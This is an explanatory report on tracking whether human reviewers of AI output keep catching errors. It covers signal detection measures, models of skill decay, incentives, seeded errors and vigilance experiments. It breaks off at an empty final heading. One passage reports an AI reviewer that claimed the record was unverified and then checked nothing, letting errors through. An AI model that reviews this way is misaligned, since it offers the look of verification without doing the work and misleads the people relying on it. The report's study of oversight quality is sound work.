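# Measuring over time whether human reviewers can still catch AI errors

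## What a catch rate measures and why it can change

Many organisations that use AI systems have a person check the output before anyone relies on it. Engineers approve code that an AI agent wrote, and radiologists confirm or correct an automated reading of a scan. The law sometimes requires human oversight, as in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, under which people must be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. These checks help only to the extent that reviewers notice errors, and reviewers may get better or worse at this over the years as staff, workloads and AI systems change. There is little data on whether they do. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that it is unclear how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI, at a time when AI generates half of the new code at Google.

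The manager of a software team whose engineers review changes proposed by AI coding agents may want to know whether the engineers are as good at catching faults as they were two years ago. The review system logs every approval, rejection and comment, but the manager cannot tell from this log.

Suppose that two years ago 100 of every 1,000 changes contained a fault. The engineers sent back 80 of these and 90 of the 900 sound changes, so they approved 830 in all. Today they approve 870. The agents may have improved, so that only 43 changes in 1,000 are faulty and the engineers, who are as accurate as before, miss about 9 of them. Or 100 changes may still be faulty, and the engineers now catch only 40 and miss 60. The log can't show which of these happened, because it doesn't record faults that everyone missed.

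Real review data have the same gap. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents, across 11,429 reviews. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their inline comments fell by 22%. Over the same period, approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell, and the median size of the agents' changes stayed flat. The paper concludes that reviewers grew used to approving. That may well be right, but the size of a change is a poor indicator of whether it is faulty, and reviewers who had correctly learned that an agent seldom errs would produce much the same data. Without a count of the faulty changes that were approved, nobody can compute what share of faulty changes the reviewers caught.

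The override rate, the share of AI recommendations that people reverse, does little better. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) describes it as a core indicator of well-calibrated trust in organisational research, but warns that production systems often fail to link a person's later action to the AI output it reversed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, arguing that an operator who never overrides a machine known to err is not reviewing. The comparison works for that extreme case but less well for intermediate rates, because someone who overrides 5% of the outputs of a machine that errs 5% of the time may be reversing correct outputs and missing the errors.

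Thin review records do not prove neglect either, because maintainers may inspect a change without leaving a comment, as *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) points out. For *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a fintech startup, the researchers had to ask two engineers privately whether they read every changed line of work built by AI agents. Even if an engineer truthfully says yes, the manager still doesn't know whether they found the errors.

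### What goes into the number

The catch rate, which psychologists call the hit rate, is the share of the errors present that reviewers flag. It needs to be read alongside the false-alarm rate, the share of sound items that reviewers wrongly flag. Two years ago the team in the example had a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Prevalence, the share of reviewed items that contain an error, was also 10%. The 20 faults the engineers missed were escaped errors, which are errors that pass review and are discovered later or never.

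Measuring a catch rate is hard because someone has to know how many errors there were to catch. For natural errors, which arise in the work itself, an organisation can pay independent experts to re-examine a sample of approved items. It can also wait for errors that reviewers missed to surface, but faults in last month's changes have had less time to cause trouble than faults in changes made two years ago. A catch rate based on these known misses will therefore tend to look better for recent work even if nothing has improved. Seeded errors avoid the problem because someone plants a known number of faults in the material and counts how many the reviewers find. However, the result covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

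The organisation also has to decide what counts as a catch. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), a study of AI systems as code reviewers, one configuration of the model Haiku accepted 28 wrong patches but named the defect in 16 of those reviews. Those 16 reviews are misses if the scorer looks only at the verdict, but catches if the scorer reads the comments. Human reviewers also approve work they have doubts about, with comments such as "this looks off, but fine for now". If a team changed its scoring rule between two rounds, its catch rate would change even if its reviewers performed the same.

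The catch rate also depends on the reviewer's tools. Assisted detection is performance with the usual automated checkers switched on, and unaided detection is performance without them. The gap may be very large. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial test of how well people work with an AI assistant. When they gave a current model a draft containing errors together with its source, the model corrected every error in all 15 runs. A reviewer with such a tool could score a perfect catch rate on that kind of item while contributing nothing. Assisted detection is the relevant figure for predicting what reaches customers. Unaided detection matters when the tool is down, or when it misses the same faults as the system that wrote the code. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends periodically measuring the unaided catch rate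 on seeded faults to check that reviewers are still competent.

### Separating ability from caution

A reviewer can reach a catch rate of 100% by flagging everything. Peh and colleagues note that a test that scores only hits rewards reviewers for being suspicious. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed in the 1950s, addresses this problem by splitting performance into two quantities.

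The theory assumes that each item gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness. Faulty items give a stronger impression on average, but some sound items look worse than some faulty ones. The reviewer flags an item when the impression passes a cutoff. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions from faulty and sound items. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means that the reviewer needs strong evidence before flagging, and a negative c means that the reviewer flags readily.

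d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1.

For the team two years ago, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28, which gives a d′ of about 2.12 and a c of about 0.22. Suppose that in a test today the team has a catch rate of 65% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. Its d′ is now about 2.27 and its c about 0.75. The engineers tell faulty from sound code at least as well as before, and the catch rate fell because c rose. A manager who concluded from the fifteen-point fall that they had become worse at telling the two apart would be wrong. The table compares this team with one whose catch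 rate also fell to 65% but whose false-alarm rate stayed at 10%. All rows assume 1,000 changes, 100 of them faulty.

| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Escaped errors | Changes approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 80% | 10% | 20 | 830 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Today, more reluctant to flag | 65% | 3% | 35 | 908 | 2.27 | 0.75 |
| Today, less able to discriminate | 65% | 10% | 35 | 845 | 1.67 | 0.45 |

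The more reluctant team now misses 35 faults, up from 20. Its overall accuracy still rose, from 89% of decisions correct to about 94%, because the large majority of changes are sound and the engineers now wrongly flag fewer of them. A manager who tracked only accuracy would see improvement and one who tracked only the catch rate would see decline, but neither would know whether the engineers needed a lower cutoff or more training. Instructions, incentives and time can lower the cutoff, while training people to recognise faults they cannot currently see is slower and costs more.

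Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose signal detection as a general framework for human oversight of AI. They argue that oversight depends on detecting errors reliably, and they count unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones. They also argue that features of the task, the system and the person can each affect both sensitivity and the tendency to report an error. They note that someone must choose a standard of fairness before reviewers can detect unfairness. Code review also needs an agreed standard, though the need is less obvious, because two engineers may disagree about whether a behaviour is a bug or outside the request. Until someone settles that, the item has no right answer and cannot count towards a catch rate.

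*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment in which people's criterion, the amount of evidence they needed before saying yes, changed without a significant change in accuracy or sensitivity (d′). In the experiment, 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of sixteen words, some with the help of AI output that was right 70% of the time. People who received a recommendation needed less evidence to declare a theme present than people working alone, while people who received only tools for exploring the evidence kept roughly the unassisted standard. Knowledge of the task predicted better d′ but did not protect against the shift. The participants were lay people doing twenty word puzzles, and a "hit" meant finding a theme, not catching an AI error, so the size of the effect will not carry over to code review. The experiment still shows that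 comparing accuracy alone can miss a change in criterion, which applies to code review too.

A rate of 0% or 100% makes z infinite, which happens often when a test contains few errors. The usual correction, which Peh and colleagues adopt, adds one half to the number of catches and one to the number of errors, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%. The same correction applies to false alarms. Averaging reviewers' rates before computing d′ can also make a pool look less able than its members. If one reviewer catches 95% of errors with 30% false alarms and another catches 50% with 1.5%, each has a d′ of 2.17, but their averaged rates give a d′ of 1.60. It is safer to compute d′ for each reviewer and then average, provided that each has seen enough items.

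### Why the rate moves

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly to catch an error. Each of these conditions can fail for its own reasons.

A catch rate can fall because reviewers lose skill. Engineers who no longer write much code may lose the close knowledge of a codebase they need to spot errors in a change, a worry that Chan and colleagues raise about AI research itself. Turnover can cause the same drop. Suppose ten reviewers each catch 80% of errors. If four leave and their replacements each catch 55%, the pool's catch rate falls to 70%, although no reviewer has got worse.

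A reviewer's effort and trust can change while their skill stays the same. A reviewer who has seen a hundred good changes in a row may skim the next one, or may read it fully but demand stronger evidence before objecting. Skimming should lower d′, because the reviewer notices less of what distinguishes faulty work from sound work. Demanding stronger evidence raises c. Workload tends to have the same effects. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set the goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged code changes per engineer. Under a target like that, reviewers have a reason not to object, and Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets that reward quick acceptance among the conditions that undermine oversight.

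Better tools may raise the assisted catch rate while the unaided rate stays the same or falls. They can also affect the people who use them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies AI models as overseers, describes two competing expectations about the effect of a long, careful-looking record of how an AI reached its answer. The record might make errors harder to see, which would lower sensitivity (d′), or it might give the overseer more steps to doubt, which would shift the response criterion (c). Human reviewers could be affected in similar ways.

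The remaining causes lie in the material under review. When errors become rarer, people tend to flag less. Up to a point they should, because the cutoff for flagging that gives the best expected outcome depends on how common errors are, as well as on how harmful misses and false alarms are.

Changes in the difficulty of the errors are harder to deal with. Suppose half of an agent's errors are easy and half are hard, and reviewers catch 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones, for an overall catch rate of 80%. If a new version of the agent stops making the easy errors, the catch rate falls to 65%, even though the same people are working exactly as before. If false alarms stay at 10%, d′ also falls, from 2.12 to 1.67, the same as for the team in the table that could no longer discriminate as well. Signal detection separates reviewers' ability from their caution, but not from the difficulty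 of the errors, so comparing two years requires errors of known, equal difficulty in both.

Several of these causes usually act together, though a system update or a change of personnel can change the catch rate by itself. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) treats two questions as open: how often to repeat an empirical test, and whether either of these events should trigger one.

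### Capacity, performance and need

Reviewers do not always catch the errors they could, and catching the same share as last year may no longer be enough. Chan and colleagues, who propose metrics for AI companies to track, distinguish between oversight capacity, the oversight achieved and the oversight needed. Capacity includes understanding as well as resources such as staff time and monitoring tools. An organisation may leave capacity unused because of cost or negligence. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved.

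The way a catch rate is obtained determines what it measures. If engineers review a set of test changes, knowing it is a test and with time to spare, the rate measures what they are capable of. To measure how they perform in everyday work, including when they are busy, someone can seed errors in their ordinary queue that they cannot tell from the rest. If the team catches 90% of errors in the test and 65% in the queue, more training is probably the wrong remedy.

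Neither figure shows how much oversight the work needs. The work needs more oversight when AI agents produce more per hour or when single decisions carry higher stakes, and less when the agents make fewer errors. One way to measure what oversight achieves is to compare how the AI system performs with and without it. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, lists this comparison among the measures recorded from a 2025 research seminar. The comparison has to include the harm that reviewers do by rejecting good work. Higher volume alone can let more faults through, even if the catch rate stays the same. If the team keeps catching 80% of faults while its agents go from 1,000 changes a month to 3,000, with one in ten still faulty, then 60 faults escape each month instead of 20. To keep the number at 20, the engineers would have to catch about 93% of faults while reading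 three times as much.

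## Models of how much people check and how skill is kept

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation can weaken the skills of the people who back it up. The paper describes industrial plants in which a control system ran the process while an operator watched for trouble and took over when it came. Operators learned the skills for taking over by running the process by hand, and automation had removed that work. Bainbridge wrote that a formerly experienced operator who has only been monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". Yet taking over calls for more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong.

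Diagnosing a fault depends on practice too. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Former manual operators monitored the first automated plants, and Bainbridge reported a concern that these plants relied on skills that later operators would never acquire. If the same holds for AI review, a reviewer pool's catch rate could hold steady for years and fall only as the people who learned the work before automation leave.

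Bainbridge also described an attention problem that can affect even fully skilled operators. Nobody can stay attentive to a display on which almost nothing happens for much more than half an hour, and operators do not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't help, because people can write down numbers without noticing them. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, since their operators get the least practice.

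Bainbridge did not quantify how quickly skill fades or how much checking declines. Several recent models do, but they rely on strong assumptions. In some, an organisation pays to maintain skill, while others hold skill fixed and predict how much effort a reviewer will make.

### A better checker and a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, consider an organisation whose reviewers work with an automated checker that sometimes becomes unavailable, such as a software team with a code-analysis service. They measure every source of evidence in units of d′². The squares are convenient because they add: if the reviewer and the checker supply independent evidence and the reviewer combines it as well as possible, a reviewer with an unaided d′ of 1.5 and a checker with a d′ of 2 reach a joint d′ of 2.5 (2.25 + 4 = 6.25). In the model,

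d′² = baseline + human capability + checker

The baseline is what people without training in the task could detect, and human capability is what expertise adds. The last term falls to zero when the checker fails. The false-alarm rate stays at 5%.

Extra evidence helps less when there is already a lot of it. Suppose reviewers have a capability of 0.48 and training would add 1. If they work with a weak checker that adds 2.25, training raises the catch rate from about 53% to 64%. With a strong checker that adds 16, training raises it only from 99.3% to 99.5%. An organisation that weighs the cost of training against the harm from missed errors will therefore pay for less human skill once it has the strong checker.

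Gan and Gan solved the model for three checkers. Capability fades by 15% per period, and the organisation can restore it through training or by reserving some routine work for people. The organisation bears the full harm of every missed error. The table shows the situation after the checker has worked for a long time, and what happens when it then fails.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Human capability | Detection while the checker works | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
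|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These outcomes are simulated using parameters chosen for illustration. Over a long run that includes both working and interrupted periods, the organisation misses 8.8% of errors with the best checker and 15.0% with the weakest. During interruptions alone, it misses 41.3% with the best checker and 23.0% with the weakest. The choice with the better average can therefore leave the organisation less able to catch errors during interruptions, and a manager who looked only at the yearly average would not see this.

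The organisation can immediately recover some of its ability to catch errors by flagging items more readily. If it accepts false alarms on 20% of sound items instead of 5%, detection at the start of the interruption rises from 21.5% to 50.6%, with no change in anyone's skill. It can also decide in advance to keep enough capability to catch at least half of all errors during any interruption. This would add about 15% to the costs of the organisation with the best checker and nothing to the costs of the other two.

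An organisation that plans to retrain people once the checker fails still has to get through the wait. Suppose the work requires a capability of 1, people lose 10% of their capability per period, and training that starts when the checker fails first helps four periods later. The team must cover the present period and the next three with the skill it has. If it starts at 1, it falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729, below the requirement each time. To end at 1 it must start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.372. In general,

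starting stock = required capability ÷ (share surviving each period)^(periods until training counts − 1)

With the illustration's baseline and 5% false-alarm rate, a team that must always catch at least half of the errors has to be catching about 60% when the interruption begins. It can start lower if trainees are already on their way, or if checking by hand during the interruption keeps people in practice.

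This calculation holds whatever caused the skill to fade. The claim that better checkers lead organisations to keep less skill holds less generally, because skill and tools can be complements, each making the other more useful. For example, a warning that only an experienced engineer can interpret gives a team a reason to train engineers. In the model, skill and tools can be complements when the organisation tolerates a false-alarm rate below about 2.3% and catches fewer than half of the errors. The cutoff for flagging is then so strict that most errors are missed, and a little more evidence from either skill or tools gets many of them flagged. But a better checker still reduces investment in skill if the existing checker, with only the baseline evidence, already catches at least half of the errors.

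The sums also assume that the reviewer and the checker have independent evidence. If both rely on the same mistaken specification, they will miss the same errors and the squares will not add. The model leaves out automation bias, since it assumes that reviewers make the best possible use of the checker's output. Gan and Gan cite declines in unaided performance in colonoscopy and aviation, but say these data do not isolate the mechanism.

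Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm that decides how much work to route through its employees when an AI system does the work better. An employee's skill adds to output only when the AI fails. Skill erodes when the AI does the work, and employees rebuild it by staying involved, partly through the practice that failures give them. To hold skill constant, the firm must involve its employees in a share h of the work:

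h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here γ is the rate of erosion, φ the rate of learning and π the probability that the AI fails. With the rates from one of the paper's numerical examples (γ = 0.3, φ = 0.5), h is 57% when the AI fails 45% of the time, 86% when it fails 10% of the time and 98% when it fails 1% of the time. A more reliable AI also gives the firm less reason to provide this practice, because the firm expects to need the skill less often.

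The two models give different results when an AI system gets better at its work without failing less often. In Singh and colleagues' model, if employees cannot leave, a firm that expects such an improvement does not change how much it involves them today. In Gan and Gan's model, a better checker reduces investment in skill, because human expertise adds information even while the checker is working. Singh and colleagues also find that if employees can change jobs, the firm may shift practice from its least skilled employees to its more skilled ones, who value practice most. The average skill of a pool of reviewers could then hide a growing gap between its members.

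The formula for h assumes that employees learn little from AI output that turns out to be correct. *The Institutional Window* (2026) relaxes this assumption and finds that h still rises with reliability unless checking a correct output teaches exactly as much as diagnosing a failure. However, the rise may be modest. If a correct output teaches half as much as a failure, the same rates give an h of 45% when the AI fails 45% of the time and 54% when it fails 1% of the time. Reading sound code closely probably teaches an engineer something about the codebase, so a steep rise in h looks doubtful for code review, at least where people actually read the code.

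### How long it pays to check

People partly decide for themselves how closely to read. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models this decision with the mathematics of search. A reviewer receives an AI draft that contains a defect with probability p. If there is a defect, finding it takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). Repairing it takes R minutes, while missing it adds c minutes of work later, often for somebody else. The reviewer is calibrated, meaning they know p, and chooses V to minimise the expected total time.

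As the reviewer reads on without finding anything, a remaining defect becomes less likely and each further minute is worth less. After V minutes, the probability that the draft had a defect and the reviewer has not found it is p·e^(−V/κ). Checking stops paying when that probability has fallen to

p† = κ / (c − R)

In Lijo's example, finding a defect takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 minutes, and missing it counts as a loss of 600 minutes, so p† is about 0.85%. If the share of defective drafts, p, is below p†, the reviewer should not check at all. Otherwise the best checking time is κ × ln(p/p†). The table applies these formulas to AI systems of different quality and gives the resulting catch rates.

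| Drafts with a defect | Best checking time | Drafts with an escaped defect | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% | 92% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 0.85% | 83% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% | 58% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% | 15% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% | 0% |

The reviewer always stops checking at the same remaining risk of a defect, p†. When the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the work takes eight minutes less, but just as many defects escape. Quality improves only once the AI is good enough that the reviewer doesn't check its work, or if something lowers p†. For example, a tool that halved the time needed to find a defect would halve the number that escape.

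The catch rate in the last column drops from 92% to 58%, although the reviewer is as skilled as before and makes the right choice at every step. A rule that the catch rate must never fall would require this reviewer to spend more time than the extra catches save. Such a rule may still be sensible if the organisation has underestimated the harm from a missed defect.

Suppose the reviewer trusts the AI too much. If 10% of drafts are defective but the reviewer believes that only 1% are, they check each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3 and miss ten times as many defects. This saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft, but the total time, including dealing with the extra defects, rises by 33.5 minutes. Trusting the AI too little by the same factor adds only about 7 minutes, so an uncertain reviewer does better to trust it too little than too much.

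In the model, over-trust makes work faster and worse, or at least no slower and no better, for any relationship between checking time and detection. The flat escape rate holds only with the particular search formula and a reviewer who reads for a fixed time. If the reviewer stops at the first defect, escapes fall slightly as drafts get worse, from 0.84% when 2% of drafts are defective to 0.60% when 30% are. The model also omits false alarms and holds κ constant, so a reviewer who checks less never loses skill. If Bainbridge was right, checking less now would make each defect slower to find later, which would raise p†.

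Lijo tested some of the predictions on AI reviewers rather than people. A Claude Sonnet 5.5 model checked short financial briefs against company filings, with nine figures in each brief and at most one seeded error. Its instructions counted each look at a filing as 3 minutes of work and each missed error as 10 hours lost, so checking all nine figures saved time on average when more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. When the model knew the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it looked up either none of the figures or all nine, so the theory's smooth curve appeared only in the average across reviews.

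In another part of the experiment, 30% of the briefs were wrong, but Lijo told some of the reviewers that the figure was 3%. Those reviewers made about seven fewer lookups per brief than reviewers who knew the true figure. They let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, while the others let none through. Every time an error got through, the reviewer had not looked up a line that would have exposed it. Warning reviewers to treat the stated record as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer repeated that the record was unverified and then checked nothing. The experiment could not properly test the flat escape rate, because a reviewer who looked up all nine lines caught every error.

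There is some evidence that people adjust their effort too. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The same people gave AI predictions too little weight overall, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, so reduced effort alone does not show over-trust.

### What it costs to pay for vigilance

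The reviewer in Lijo's model considers the full loss from a missed defect, but an employee may not. If the reviewer in the example expected to bear only 60 of the 600 minutes lost, checking would stop being worthwhile once the error rate fell to 10%, instead of 0.85%. The employer would then have to give the reviewer another reason to check. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argued in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025) that this becomes more expensive as AI improves. According to Wharton's summary of this research, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational firm may respond by delaying adoption, relying on the AI alone or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

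*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) derives the result as a special case of a more general theorem. The employer cannot see effort and pays for correct output, so checking raises the reviewer's pay only on the few items where the AI has erred. Suppose a careful check costs the reviewer $2 worth of effort and always finds any error, while skimming finds none. A bonus for each correct item then makes the careful check worthwhile only if the bonus times the AI's error rate exceeds $2. The required bonus is therefore inversely proportional to the error rate: it must exceed $20 when the AI errs on 10% of items, $200 at 1%, and $2,000 at 0.1%.

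Yin and colleagues prove that, as the error rate p falls, the cost still rises without limit under any pay scheme that depends only on whether the output is correct, including spot checks of ordinary items and bonuses for overall accuracy. However, their lower bound for this general case rises much more slowly than the cost of simple bonuses. For reviewers who care only about average pay, it grows with the logarithm of 1/p, so it triples as the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, while 1/p grows a hundredfold. The proof does not show that a scheme this cheap exists. The steep increase is therefore established only for simple bonuses, and it is not known how much a better scheme could save.

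The setup also rules out fines, since pay can never fall below zero. Fining reviewers for each missed error would let the employer avoid the huge wage bill, though in the example the fine would have to reach $2,000 at an error rate of 0.1%. More importantly, reviewers in the model care only about money and effort. A radiologist who fears harming a patient, or an engineer who will have to repair the system at night, has other reasons to look for errors. Wharton's summary states that professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but this does not follow from the contracting model, which does not include norms.

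As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose that the employer seed errors in a small random share of the AI's output and pay reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. In the example, if 2% of items contain a seeded error, a bonus of a little over $100 per correction is enough to make checking worthwhile, however rarely the AI errs on its own. This costs the employer about $2 per item. The scheme works only if reviewers cannot recognise the seeded items without checking them. Yin and colleagues tested its statistical benefits on survey and protein data, but they assumed how effort responds to pay and did not show that real reviewers would respond this way. Bainbridge had considered a similar idea and warned that operators would stop trusting a computer whose failure rate was artificially raised.

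Wharton's summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people can focus their effort where errors are likely. This would make vigilance take less effort without any seeding, but only if the AI's weaknesses stay the same from one version to the next.

### What repeated measurements could confirm or refute

If skill is fading, unaided d′ should fall in declared tests where reviewers have plenty of time and strong reasons to try. Gan and Gan's model implies that unaided d′ falls after a better checker is introduced, even while the assisted catch rate rises. The decline should be largest where reviewers have lost the most practice and smaller where training has replaced that practice. If unaided d′ holds steady for years after practice has dropped, skill erodes slowly in that kind of work and the reserve calculation needs a much lower rate of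 loss. Bainbridge's concern about later generations suggests also comparing reviewers who learned the work before automation with those who joined afterwards.

If reviewers put in less effort, their scores on declared tests would stay the same, but they would catch fewer of the errors seeded in their ordinary queue. Lijo's model predicts that, as long as checking is worth the effort, a fall in the AI's error rate from 20% to 10% should cut checking time per item by as many minutes as a fall from 10% to 5%, and the number of escaped errors per 1,000 items should stay flat. If escapes fall in proportion to the AI's error rate, reviewers are catching a constant share of errors, and the prediction is wrong for them. If escapes rise while the AI improves and the stakes stay the same, over-trust is a plausible explanation, though only an independent re-examination of approved items can establish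 the true error rate.

The speed of recovery would help show whether reviewers have been checking less or have lost skill. Reviewers who have been checking less can start checking more as soon as their manager corrects their beliefs about the AI or changes their incentives. Reviewers who have lost skill need time to retrain, and in Gan and Gan's illustration the organisation with the best checker still detects only 62.6% of errors five periods into an interruption. Researchers could test the contracting model by measuring whether, as the AI improves, the catch rate falls under a fixed bonus for correct output but not under a bonus for finding seeded errors.

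None of these patterns would identify the cause if the tool, the workload and the mix of errors all changed in the same year. Gan and Gan therefore propose introducing a checker to different teams in random order. The seeding rate also has to stay the same between rounds, because in these models reviewers look harder when they expect more errors or a reward for finding them.

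## Laboratory experiments on rare errors and trust in automation

The models above assume that people check less when errors are rare or when a tool is reliable. Psychologists have studied both effects in the laboratory, where the experimenter sets the number of errors and knows where each one is. Most participants were students looking for shapes, weapons or instrument faults, but several experiments tested radiologists reading mammograms.

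### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, the British air force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines late in a watch. In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), Norman Mackworth described studying the problem with a pointer that moved around a blank dial in one-second steps. Occasionally the pointer took a double step, and the participant had to press a key. Participants missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in each of the next three half-hours. Their performance declined much less when Mackworth told them whether they had caught each double step.

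Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement, and later experimenters found it in cyber intrusion detection, train operation and industrial process control. Part of the decrement comes from people raising their criterion for reporting a signal as they learn that signals are rare. Raja Parasuraman showed in *Memory Load and Event Rate Control Sensitivity Decrements in Sustained Attention* (1979) that sensitivity also falls when events come quickly and people must compare each one with a standard held in memory.

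Mackworth's percentages do not carry over to code review, because a double step in his test is gone within a second, while an engineer can reread a change or take a break. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in screening tasks, too, the image stays in view until the expert moves on. Experiments on visual search, where people look through a still image for a target, are closer to code review.

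### Why people miss rare targets

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported the best-known result in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). When they reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Wolfe and colleagues found this low-prevalence effect again in 2007, when people searched simulated airport X-rays for guns and knives. The main change was in people's criterion, meaning that they became less willing to call an ambiguous object a weapon.

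Some of this shift is sensible. For a reviewer with a given d′, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

c = ln[(sound items ÷ faulty items) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)] ÷ d′

The table shows what the engineers from the first example, with a d′ of 2.12, should do at three levels of prevalence. It assumes that a missed fault is ten times as bad as a wrongly rejected change.

| Changes with a fault | Best criterion (c) | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
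|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.09 | 98% | 51% |
| 10% | −0.05 | 87% | 16% |
| 1% | 1.08 | 49% | 1.6% |

Even if reviewers adjust their cutoff optimally, their catch rate halves as the prevalence of errors falls from 50% to 1%. Real people may adjust their cutoff more or less than is optimal.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out how consistent the shift is. Each compared a condition with targets in 40–60% of images to one with targets in 1–30%. Rarity raised the criterion by about 1.8 standard deviations, while the average difference in sensitivity was small (0.13) and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 1.8 figure is probably too high, because the larger and more precise studies found smaller shifts, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable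 data.

Feedback after every image made the shift larger by about one standard deviation. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Without feedback, people who keep answering "nothing there" may begin to doubt that they would recognise a target. In some classification tasks, they then start counting borderline cases as targets instead, which is called prevalence-induced concept change. A code reviewer who hears little about the results of past reviews might therefore respond to rarer faults by objecting to trivial ones. Caruso and colleagues suggest that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the low-prevalence effect in workplaces where feedback is slow or absent.

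How well people find a target depends on how often that kind of target appears, as well as on how common targets are overall. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) used data from a game in which players searched luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency. If code reviewers behave similarly, they could often miss a fault that an AI agent makes once a year, even if they are good at finding the ones it makes every week.

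Attempts to stop people from missing targets more often when they are rare have mostly failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes in 2007, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one increased detection of rare targets. It placed short bursts of images with many targets and with feedback between long stretches with few targets and no feedback, but it also increased false alarms. False feedback had a similar effect in a mammography task, where experimenters exaggerated how many cancers people had missed and people became too ready to flag cases. An employer could hardly mislead reviewers this way for long. Airports project images of weapons into scans of real luggage, partly to help screeners catch rare targets. Planting extra targets is not certain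 to help, however, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did not improve cancer detection over having two people screen each case.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued that many of these misses come from hasty key presses rather than a failure to see the target. Participants who answer "no" hundreds of times get faster, and sometimes press "no" just as they notice the target. When participants could correct their last answer, they caught many of their own mistakes. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) offered the same option in a simulated baggage search, and people still often missed rare weapons. Hasty key presses therefore explain some of the misses in simple tasks, but not all of the effect.

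The most useful study for a manager is *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital screening service, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in everyday work and 12% of the same cancers in the session, so the difficulty of the cancers cannot explain the difference. The rarity of cancer in everyday work may not explain all of it either, because the radiologists in the session knew that they were in a study and that no patient would be called back because of their answers.

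### Relying on an automated aid

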